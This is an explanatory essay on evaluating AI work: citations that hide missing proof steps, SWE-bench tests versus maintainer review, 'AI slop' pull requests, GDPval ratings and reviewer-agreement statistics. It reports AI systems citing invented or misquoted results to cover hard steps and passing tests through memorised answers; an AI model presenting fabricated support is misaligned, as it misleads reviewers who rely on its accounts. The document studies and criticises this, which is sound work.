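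The team graded the responses in two stages because experts were scarce. Most of the team's mathematicians did not specialize in the relevant areas. They first went through the 212 responses quickly, accepting that some of their judgments would be unreliable, and kept 27 candidates. Specialists on the team then examined these carefully and asked outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

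This order saves the specialists' time, but it makes false rejections hard to discover. The specialists concentrated on the 27 survivors, so a good solution that a non-specialist had misunderstood could easily stay rejected. So could a good solution among the 488 responses that Aletheia's checker removed earlier. Thirteen is therefore the number of useful solutions the team found, and Aletheia may have produced more.

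The number of solutions the team believed were new also fell with closer checking, from nine at one point to four. Checking what each problem meant and whether anyone had already solved it took longer than any other part of the work. Two of the four new results solved a whole problem and two solved part of one. In the other nine cases, Aletheia had either found a published solution or arrived at an answer that turned out to be in the literature. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself.

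Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, one of the new results, and four passed it. The fifth objected to an important step that Aletheia had justified only by mentioning "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". After debating it, they still disagreed about how much a writer can leave out by calling something standard, so the team published a solution from a different run.

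### A citation in place of the hard step

A citation can hide a missing argument even better than the word "standard" can, because it looks like evidence that somebody has already supplied the argument. ChatGPT's failed solutions to Problems 4 and 5 in First Proof's June tests, labeled 4C and 5C in the published reviews, are good examples.

Problem 4 came from Larry Guth, a mathematician at MIT. It asked for a proof that if a map from one four-dimensional box to another does not enlarge any two-dimensional area, the side lengths of the boxes must satisfy one of two inequalities. ChatGPT presented a "Quoted Theorem" essentially equivalent to the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement. The rest of the solution derived the required result from this theorem, and one reviewer said that it "trivially deduces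 the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated".

The conclusion of 4C is true, but it earns no credit because the question already stated it. In a problem that begins "prove that", only the support can earn credit.

The fault in 5C is harder to see. Problem 5 gives an equation for a quantity that changes randomly over time. The task was to determine whether the system can have more than one invariant distribution, a pattern of probabilities that stays the same as time passes. ChatGPT correctly answered that it cannot. Its proof required a certain property to hold from every starting point, and ChatGPT cited a published result for this. But that result guarantees the property only from "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero.

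The difficulty lies in those exceptions, because ChatGPT's proof measured probability using one invariant distribution it had already found. A second invariant distribution, if it existed, could be concentrated entirely on starting points to which the first gives probability zero, so a result that excludes those points can't rule it out. ChatGPT had called this property the "key point", but misquoted a source to support it.

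A reviewer can expose such a gap by replacing each citation with "assume that" and rereading the proof. 4C then assumes the theorem it is meant to prove. 5C assumes that there are no exceptional starting points, and a specialist would immediately ask why. The reviewer still has to open the cited sources, but now knows which one to read first.

The same fault appeared elsewhere in the tests. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 3 relied on an inequality that its sources did not contain. Reviewers noted that a slightly weaker inequality would amount to a form of an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as the famous conjecture behind the problem. UCLA's solution to Problem 3 cited the literature for a comparison theorem that was false, and the reviewers constructed a counterexample. For Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had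 defined that concept in the generality the problem required.

OpenAI's prompt may have contributed to ChatGPT's mistakes. It required "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement and instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof. Those instructions push a model that can't prove the hard step toward citing something instead. But the other systems had different instructions and also produced bad citations, so the prompt can't be the full explanation. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that AI solutions generally tended to give routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A reviewer with limited time should probably check the hardest steps first, however careful the rest looks.

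### Good answers that differ from the key

Marking only the final answer can also be too harsh. Answer keys follow particular conventions and sometimes contain mistakes, so a reviewer who applies one strictly may fail a defensible answer.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tried to measure this while testing a system for checking AI answers. Theoria rewrites an answer as a series of small steps, each of which must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. AI judges then check whether the justification covers everything that changed in the step, so a step can fail even if its result is true. When a judge objects, a filter checks whether the objections are pedantic, and a single serious one is enough to uphold the rejection. After a limited number of repair attempts, Theoria either certifies the answer or declines to.

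They ran it on 185 questions from a verified part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and it certified 105 answers. Of these, 96 matched the answer key, for a strict score of 91.4%. For the other nine, the two AI models that graded the answers found a defensible dispute with the key, for example about a convention or how to read the question. Counting all nine as correct gave a favorable score of 100%.

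Saldivar and Slivinski's follow-up suggests that 100% is too high. A panel of four AI models voted on the nine disputes twice, once without knowing which answer was Theoria's and once with the answers labeled. An answer needed three votes to win. Theoria's answer won both times on two questions, the answer key's won both times on one, and the other six were ambiguous. Crediting Theoria with only its two clear wins gives it 98 out of 105 (93.3%), and crediting it with the ambiguous cases as well gives it 104 (99.0%).

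The panel is weak evidence. Its four models came from the Claude and GPT families, as did the two original graders, so the panel and the graders may miss the same errors. On one question, three models preferred Theoria's answer when its source was hidden, but only one did when the source was shown. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that the favorable score depends on AI adjudication and report the strict score alongside it.

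Favorable marking is also misleading if only one method receives it. Saldivar and Slivinski compared Theoria with two AI models that gave each answer a confidence score. Among the 105 answers that each model scored highest, 97 and 98 matched the key, slightly more than Theoria's 96. The two models had no favorable score, so a fair comparison has to use the strict scores, on which the three methods are about equal.

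None of these scores measures whether the reasoning was sound, because the key contains only answers. The model that supplied the answers was right on 58 of the 80 questions where Theoria declined. Some of these apparent false rejections may have been right answers with unsound support, which Theoria is supposed to decline. Someone would have to read the reasoning to find out.

Saldivar and Slivinski did test the reasoning in a separate experiment, where they planted one error in each of 95 proofs and compared Theoria's step-by-step judges with a single AI judge that read the whole proof.

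| Planted error | Proofs | Theoria caught | Single judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Almost all of the advantage came from catching hidden premises. Any judge can see a wrong number on the page, but an unstated assumption isn't there to see until Theoria's format requires it to be written down. The test did not include errors designed to fool Theoria. Theoria can also miss a misreading at the start, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least", after which every later step may still be valid, as in many of the Erdős solutions.

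### When the support matters

Unsound support does little harm when people can check the answer without it. For example, Aletheia disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, problem 397, with a simple counterexample, and anyone who verifies the counterexample can ignore how Aletheia found it. Similarly, a user can check a suggested password by trying to open the file with it. TREC's lenient score suits users who want a good guess and will confirm it elsewhere.

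Unsound support does more harm when somebody reuses it. A lawyer copies the citation into a filing along with the statement of law, and the judge reads both. Although 5C's answer is right, a mathematician who believes its proof may apply the misquoted result to another random system. If that system has two invariant distributions, the same argument will "prove" that it has only one.

The support also determines whether a method will work on the next problem. A student can simplify 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves 1/4, the right answer. The trick also works for 19/95. For 12/24, crossing out the twos gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. A teacher who checks only the answers would not see a problem with the method until the third question. In medicine, an AI system might correctly diagnose pneumonia by detecting that the X-ray came from a portable machine, which hospitals use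 for their sickest patients. In a clinic that uses portable machines for everyone, that clue would not help identify pneumonia.

How much should one right answer increase a reviewer's trust in the next? Say that a system reasons soundly on 60% of the topics it handles and unsoundly on the rest, and that it reasons the same way whenever it returns to a topic. Sound reasoning gives the right answer 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 50% of the time. The chance of a right answer on a new topic is then

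0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

After one right answer, the chance that the system reasons soundly on that topic rises from 60% to 0.57/0.77, or about 74%, and its next answer on the topic has about an 83% chance of being right. A reviewer who also reads the reasoning can estimate that second chance much better. It is 95% if the reasoning is sound and 50% if it is unsound, even though the answer just given was right.

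Checking the support is therefore most useful when the reviewer expects to rely on the same system again, and less useful for a single question whose answer is easy to confirm. Skipping the check is especially risky for developers who train a model on its final answers alone, because they also reward the method that produced those answers and will use that method many more times.

False support is usually more serious than missing support. When a correct answer has a false citation, readers may think its support has already been checked, whereas they would know to check it themselves if there were no citation.

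## Work that passes its tests but not its reviewer

Programmers check much of their code by running it. An automated test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. Passing shows only that the code gave the expected result on that input, so a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass. Few programmers would write that, but many write changes that handle the cases in the tests and mishandle others.

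SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding, contains 500 problems taken from open-source Python projects. Each starts from an issue, a user's bug report or feature request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every problem has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once someone fixes the issue. The other passes before the fix and should still pass afterward, to catch changes that break something else. The AI system sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

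In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change before merging it, looking for problems that the tests may not cover. A change might fix the bug but slow the program down, or alter behavior that users rely on. It might copy forty lines from elsewhere in the project instead of reusing them, so anyone who later finds a bug in those lines has to fix it twice. It might ignore the project's rules on naming or documentation. Maintainers often have to look after merged code for years, so they have good reason to reject code that works but is hard to understand.

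### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes to SWE-bench Verified projects. Of the four active maintainers in the study, two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

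METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, although the style may sometimes have given it away. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or requested revisions. If they did not accept it, they chose one of three main reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the change does not properly fix the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** it damages something unrelated.
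- **Code quality:** it is verbose, for example, or does not follow the project's standards.

Maintainers cited all three reasons when rejecting changes that had passed every test. So the tests missed some code that didn't work, as well as problems with style.

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the reviewed issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted only slightly more of Opus 4's work. Much of its improvement on the tests came from changes that maintainers then rejected solely for code quality.

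### Comparing with changes known to be good

A low acceptance rate could mean that the code is bad or that the maintainers are strict. To tell these apart, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. The reasoning is that if 50 out of 100 changes are good and maintainers accept 68% of good changes, they will accept 34.

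This estimate assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, 34 acceptances would mean that only about 41 of the 100 changes were good. It also assumes that maintainers are equally strict about good changes by people and by models, which is one reason to hide from them who wrote each change.

The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half of the test-passing changes were unfit to merge, though by these averages the share is closer to four in ten.

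Maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, mostly because they disagreed about finishing touches. On average, they rated these changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the changes at least 80% of the way there. METR therefore also counted any change rated at least 80% of the way there as a pass, but the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

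The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so the adjusted score of 50% in the example could be as high as 62% or as low as 42%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so it's unclear whether the project or that maintainer is stricter.

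The study has other limits. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. A model could probably fix many of the code quality problems easily once a maintainer pointed them out, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This evidence is too weak to show whether the gap was growing.

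### Tests that fail valid fixes

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a good fix did not need. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels that programmers attach to their variables. The human who fixed it happened to name a function `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that fixed the issue with a function called anything else would fail before the tests checked its output.

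In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One problem came from a human change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description mentions only one of the bugs but the tests check for all three, so models often fixed the bug they were asked to fix and still failed.

OpenAI picked these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate applies only to them, not to the whole benchmark. That rate amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

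Some models passed unfair tests because they had seen the answers in training, so a pass on such a test suggests memory more than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter as part of a later version of the software.

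These flaws also matter for METR's result, because METR assumed that any change that failed the tests would also fail review. It checked this on 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found bad tests more often, but it covered only problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. METR's check was also small, so the true rate could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would have accepted many of the changes that failed, METR's gap is too large.

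OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Human engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in a review that relied mainly on AI agents.

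An AI company has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but anyone can check examples like `get_annotation`. Programmers usually write tests with one particular solution in mind, whereas a maintainer can recognize a good solution that nobody anticipated.

### What reviewers report about AI-written code

METR hid the origin of each change, but in practice reviewers often know or suspect that a model wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries how they would handle changes written by people and those written mainly by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written changes less, and 61% required more evidence before approving them.

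Respondents also wanted different evidence for AI-written changes. For human-written changes, 41% most often approved because tests covered the risky behavior, and 28.5% because they could reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, 24% relied on tests and 55% on their own reasoning. Some said AI-generated tests can be superficial, in which case passing them means little.

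Rahman and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it. For human-written changes, 19.4% would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, and about as many would approve the change and record the doubt. For AI-written changes, 43.9% would block and only 5.5% would approve.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues report on what appears to be the same group of respondents. The table shows how many were likely to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks.

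| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behavior | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Few people would approve security-sensitive code from anyone without scrutiny. The largest difference is for restructuring, where the contributor claims the program still does exactly what it did before. Tests are weak support for that claim because they check only part of what the program does, so reviewers have to trust the contributor. The differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, since the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

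These are self-reports from people who chose to answer a survey about AI-written code. Experiments have found weaker effects. Rahman and colleagues cite one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a small revision labeled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an older experiment, 37 students accepted changes labeled as machine-written somewhat less often.

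Records of real projects show what maintainers did, but not always why. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which projects merged 37% of changes proposed by bots and 73% of those proposed by people. Bots and people propose different kinds of change, so authorship may explain only part of the difference. The paper also cites a 2014 study of 659,501 changes, which predates AI agents. That study found that an author's history with a project and ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did, so whether a change is merged depends partly on who proposed it. Another study the paper cites, of 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents, found that a merge reveals little about later code quality.

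### Changes labeled "AI slop"

Some maintainers have started to label unwanted AI-generated changes as "slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for proposed changes with such labels or with similar words in their titles. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 changes from 76 projects. The first dates from July 2024, and by the summer of 2026 contributors were proposing more than 300 a month.

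Maintainers merged 11 of the changes in the study. This isn't a merge rate for AI-written code, because the study includes only changes that a maintainer had already labeled as slop. Half of the changes closed without a merge were closed within about six and a half hours.

Raskin and colleagues read the comments on each change and classified the reasons for labeling or closing it. The table groups the main reasons that human maintainers gave, and one change can appear under several.

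| Objection | Reasons, with number of changes |
|---|---|
| Defects in the change | Makes no sense (122), does not fix the problem (64), inconsistent (49), does not build (42), poor quality (36) |
| No need for the change | Pointless (92), duplicates another change (76) |
| Missing steps | Breaks contribution guidelines (88), too little evidence of testing (67) |
| AI origin | Breaks the project's AI policy (141), looks AI-generated (117), opposition to AI on principle (9) |
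| The contributor | Suspicious profile (82) |
| No reason given | 439 |

Only the top row clearly concerns flaws in the code. "Looks AI-generated" is an objection to where the change came from, so a reviewer could raise it against a sound change. The policy violations vary, because some projects ban AI-written code altogether, while others allow it if contributors disclose it or write the description themselves.

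A project that bans AI-written code is correct by its own standard to reject a sound AI-written fix, but that rejection should not count as a defect when assessing the quality of the AI's code. Maintainers sometimes found value in changes they had labeled as slop. In 12 cases, another change replaced the one they closed, and some replacements reused parts of the original.

Many of the verdicts are also hard to interpret because maintainers didn't explain them. Raskin and colleagues write that most changes got no explanation, although their table lists only 439 of the 1,779 as unexplained. All but 100 of those 439 come from two projects, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, which account for about 42% of the labeled changes. Maintainers of those projects may have been too tired to explain their decisions or had a policy of not replying. Stated reasons can also mislead, because a maintainer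 who rejects a change on instinct may look for a more respectable objection afterwards.

### Office work that is worse but usable

Maintainers in METR's study could accept a change or request revisions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, shows how much also asking about severity can add. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

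The experts preferred the human's work to GPT-5's on most tasks, but work can be worse than an experienced professional's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had other experts rate GPT-5's work on the tasks where it had lost.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | About 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous or offensive | About 26% |
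| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was stronger | About 48% |
| Model better | The second expert preferred GPT-5's work | 23% |

The paper reports that the top two ratings combined made up 29% and that "acceptable but subpar" was the most common rating. The 48% figure for that rating is the remainder after subtracting the other ratings' shares.

Like METR's human-written changes, the 23% indicates how often a verdict depends on who gives it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that it roughly matches how often experts disagreed in the main comparison. Excluding the 23%, about 62% of the remaining losses were usable.

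Reviewers may rate work acceptable even when it is unsound. For example, an expert who did not recheck a financial summary could find it usable even though it rests on a wrong assumption.

The middle category also affects how much time a model saves. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review GPT-5's attempt. In one of the paper's scenarios, the expert reviews the attempt and redoes the whole task unless the model's work is better than the human's. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this takes about six hours per task on average, a small saving. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic work, at most 18% of all attempts, the average would fall to about three hours.

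That estimate depends on the expert spotting every bad attempt, and neither calculation includes the cost of a catastrophic mistake the expert misses. At most about 2% of GPT-5's attempts were catastrophic, a rate that might be tolerable for internal slides but not for nursing care plans.

Like METR's study, GDPval gave the model only one attempt. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives revising a legal brief after a client's comments as an example of work that GDPval leaves out.

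Newer models do much better in the comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a review that covers GPT-5.2, reports a 70.9% win rate against professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to November 2026, ranks models by Elo rating. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. Elo ratings only compare models with one another, so they can't show how much of the leader's work is unfit for use, or whether its failures are merely subpar or catastrophic.

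## How agreement between reviewers is measured

When open-source maintainers reviewed changes that their own projects had already merged, they accepted only 68% of them. Anyone who relies on a verdict therefore has reason to ask how often another reviewer would agree. One way to measure this is to have two people review the same work independently and count how often their verdicts match. The count is hard to interpret because two reviewers who pass nearly everything will usually match even if neither has read the work.

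### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose Ana and Ben review the same 100 proofs and either pass or fail each one. Their percent agreement, *P*, is the share of proofs on which they gave the same verdict. If they agreed on 85, *P* is 0.85.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Here *C* is the agreement to expect if the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Say Ana passes a share *a* of the proofs and Ben passes a share *b*. Unrelated verdicts would both be passes for a share *ab* of the proofs and both be fails for a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so

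*C* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The numerator is the amount by which the reviewers' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most by which it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Researchers often describe it with labels that Landis and Koch published in 1977, such as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "almost perfect" for anything above 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cutoffs were arbitrary.

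The statistician Kilem Gwet kept the same fraction for his statistic, AC1, but calculated chance agreement differently. If *m* is the average of *a* and *b*, then for pass-or-fail verdicts

*C* = 2*m*(1 − *m*).

Gwet assumed that reviewers guess on only some items, and that two people guessing between two verdicts will match half the time. AC1 estimates the share of guesses as 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is 100% when passes and fails are equally common and falls toward zero as one verdict becomes more common. The agreement expected from guessing, *C*, is half of that share, or 2*m*(1 − *m*). With more than two verdicts, *C* is the sum of *m*(1 − *m*) over all verdicts, divided by one less than the number of verdicts, where each *m* is the average share of items that receive that verdict.

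### The same 85% in two batches

The table shows two batches of 100 proofs. Ana and Ben agree on 85 proofs in each.

| | Mostly passes | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 84 | 43 |
| Both fail | 1 | 42 |
| Only Ana passes | 8 | 7 |
| Only Ben passes | 7 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

In the mostly-passes batch, Ana passes 92 proofs and Ben passes 91. Unrelated verdicts at those rates would match on 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09 = 0.844 of the proofs, so agreement of 0.85 barely beats chance:

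kappa = (0.85 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) ≈ 0.04.

For AC1, *m* is 0.915 and chance agreement is 2 × 0.915 × 0.085 = 0.156, which leaves much more room above chance:

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.156) / (1 − 0.156) ≈ 0.82.

In the even batch, Ana passes 50 proofs and Ben 51. Chance agreement is about 0.5 under both methods, so both statistics come to 0.35/0.5, or 0.70.

The fail verdicts explain the difference. Ana and Ben look equally reliable in both batches, but in the mostly-passes batch they rarely agree on which proofs are bad. Ana fails eight proofs there and Ben fails nine, but they share only one fail, and chance alone would produce 0.72 shared fails on average. The other reviewer matches only two of their 17 fail verdicts, or 12%. In the even batch, the other reviewer matches 84 of 99, or 85%.

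### Which statistic to trust

Statisticians call the low kappa in the mostly-passes batch the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault in the statistic. *C* depends on how many proofs each reviewer passed, so if Ana and Ben each passed nine in ten because nine in ten were sound, kappa counts agreement that came from good judgment as luck. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* presents AC1 as a remedy because AC1's chance term never exceeds 0.5.

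Kappa is also unstable when one verdict is rare. If three of the 84 joint passes had been joint fails, percent agreement would still be 85% and AC1 would still be about 0.81, but kappa would rise from 0.04 to 0.26. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, calculated both statistics for clinicians diagnosing personality disorders in 67 patients and found AC1 more stable.

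AC1's stability is less impressive because it can stay high even when reviewers guess. If Ana and Ben stop reading and pass 92 and 91 of the 100 proofs at random, they will agree on about 84. Kappa will be close to zero, as it should be, but AC1 will still be about 0.82. AC1 is based on the assumption that one-sided verdicts are a sign of little guessing, but a reviewer who passes nine in ten proofs without reading them also produces one-sided verdicts.

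Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise reporting at least two measures. They also warn against comparing kappa values between studies and against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1.

Kappa seems to be the better measure of whether reviewers can identify unsound work, because that ability shows in the fails. But when there are few fails, kappa is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The four counts are more useful than either statistic, because readers can calculate both from them and also see how many fails the reviewers agreed on.

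### Ordered grades, missing ratings and many reviewers

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On First Proof's four-grade scale, a split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" would count the same as a split between "essentially flawless" and "reject". Weighted kappa is meant for ordered grades like these, and makes larger disagreements count for more. The formula becomes

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (chance disagreement),

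where each disagreement counts in proportion to its weight. With linear weights, splits of one, two and three grades count as 1, 2 and 3. With quadratic weights they count as 1, 4 and 9. If every disagreement counts as 1, the result is ordinary kappa.

The weights reflect a judgment about which disagreements matter most. On First Proof's scale, flawless work and work needing minor revisions both pass, but work needing major revisions fails. Standard weights treat a disagreement between flawless and minor revisions the same as one between minor and major revisions, so a researcher who cares about passing should also calculate agreement on pass or fail alone.

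Cohen's kappa requires two reviewers who have both graded every item. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa but works with any number of reviewers and with missing ratings. It handles unordered categories, ordered grades or numerical scores. Alpha would suit a project like First Proof, where each solution went to two or three reviewers out of 30. Geijer and colleagues note that it does not separate a steady difference between reviewers, such as one always being stricter, from random disagreement.

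When several reviewers give numerical scores, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. If reviewers give each piece similar scores, nearly all the variation comes from these differences and the value is close to 1.

A researcher has to decide whether a constant difference in strictness counts as disagreement. Suppose Ana scores three essays 5, 6 and 8, and Ben scores them 4, 5 and 7. Ben's scores are always one point lower, so a version of the statistic that measures consistency gives 1. A version that measures absolute agreement gives a lower figure, and it is the right one to use if essays need a 5 to pass, because Ben would fail an essay that Ana passes. The researcher also has to say whether the figure describes one reviewer or the average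 of several, since averages are more reliable. Geijer and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of three reviewers and 30 varied items.

### Scientists judging reviews of Nature-family papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows the kappa paradox in real verdicts. Kim and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*, along with the original peer reviews, which the journals had published. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts, then divided the human and AI reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, such as a complaint that a figure lacks an obvious comparison.

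Forty-five scientists with expertise in the papers' fields rated the reviews' criticisms, not the papers themselves. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether it came with enough evidence. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, 908 in total.

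| Question | Criticisms | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Which question appears hardest depends on the statistic used. The scientists agreed far better on correctness than on significance when measured by percent agreement or AC1, but slightly better on significance when measured by kappa. Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure and call the agreement on correctness "almost perfect", one of the labels that Geijer and colleagues advise against using for AC1.

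The counts behind the first row can be worked out from the table. A criticism has two ratings of significance only if both scientists called it correct, so they both said "correct" 743 times. For total agreement to be 85.8%, they must both have said "incorrect" 36 times and disagreed on the other 129. So there were 201 ratings of "incorrect", and the other scientist, from the same field, agreed with only 72 of them (36%).

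By the same calculation, the second scientist matched 20% of the "incorrect" ratings for human reviewers' criticisms and 54% for AI reviewers' criticisms. Kappa also differs widely, at 0.12 for the human criticisms and 0.47 for the AI ones, but AC1 is nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.84. AI mistakes may be easier to confirm. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes complained that a paper lacked something it plainly contained, which anyone can check by looking. A mistaken criticism from a human specialist may be closer to a difference of opinion. The numbers are small, as both scientists rated the same criticism "incorrect" in only 11 cases for human reviewers and 25 for AI reviewers.

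The study's main result depends on these ratings. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were rated correct, fully significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientist had rated best. Random disagreement about significance would tend to obscure such a gap rather than create it, but a preference the scientists shared could create one. The scientists could tell which criticisms came from AI because those had a fixed layout with quoted evidence.

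### Agreeing on the answer but not on the logic

Reviewers of mathematics agree much more about conclusions than about reasoning. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) present *IMProofBench*, a set of research-level problems that require proofs. The mathematician who wrote a problem grades each AI solution from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete), and marks eight further points, such as whether the logic is faulty. To test the grading, the team had several people independently grade solutions to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgments.

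| Point | Percent agreement |
|---|---|
| The end result is correct | 93.7% |
| The AI understood the problem | 81.5% |
| The attempt is useful | 75.9% |
| It cites invented facts or results | 74.4% |
| It misunderstands a concept | 74.0% |
| It contains a mistake in calculation | 70.4% |
| It shows insight | 68.9% |
| Its logic is faulty | 66.7% |

Graders agree less often on whether the support for an answer is sound than on whether the answer is right. Two graders will nearly always agree that the final formula is correct, but they disagreed on a third of the comparisons about whether the argument for it contained a logical fault. Schmitt and colleagues excluded any comparison in which a grader chose "not sure", so agreement on the full set of solutions was probably lower.

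The percentages are also not corrected for chance. In the benchmark's main results, fewer than 20% of each model's solutions contained a calculation error. If that held in this sample, two graders marking such errors at random at the same rate would agree at least 68% of the time, so 70.4% agreement would be hardly any better than chance. The sample may have contained more errors, but a reader can't tell without the counts.

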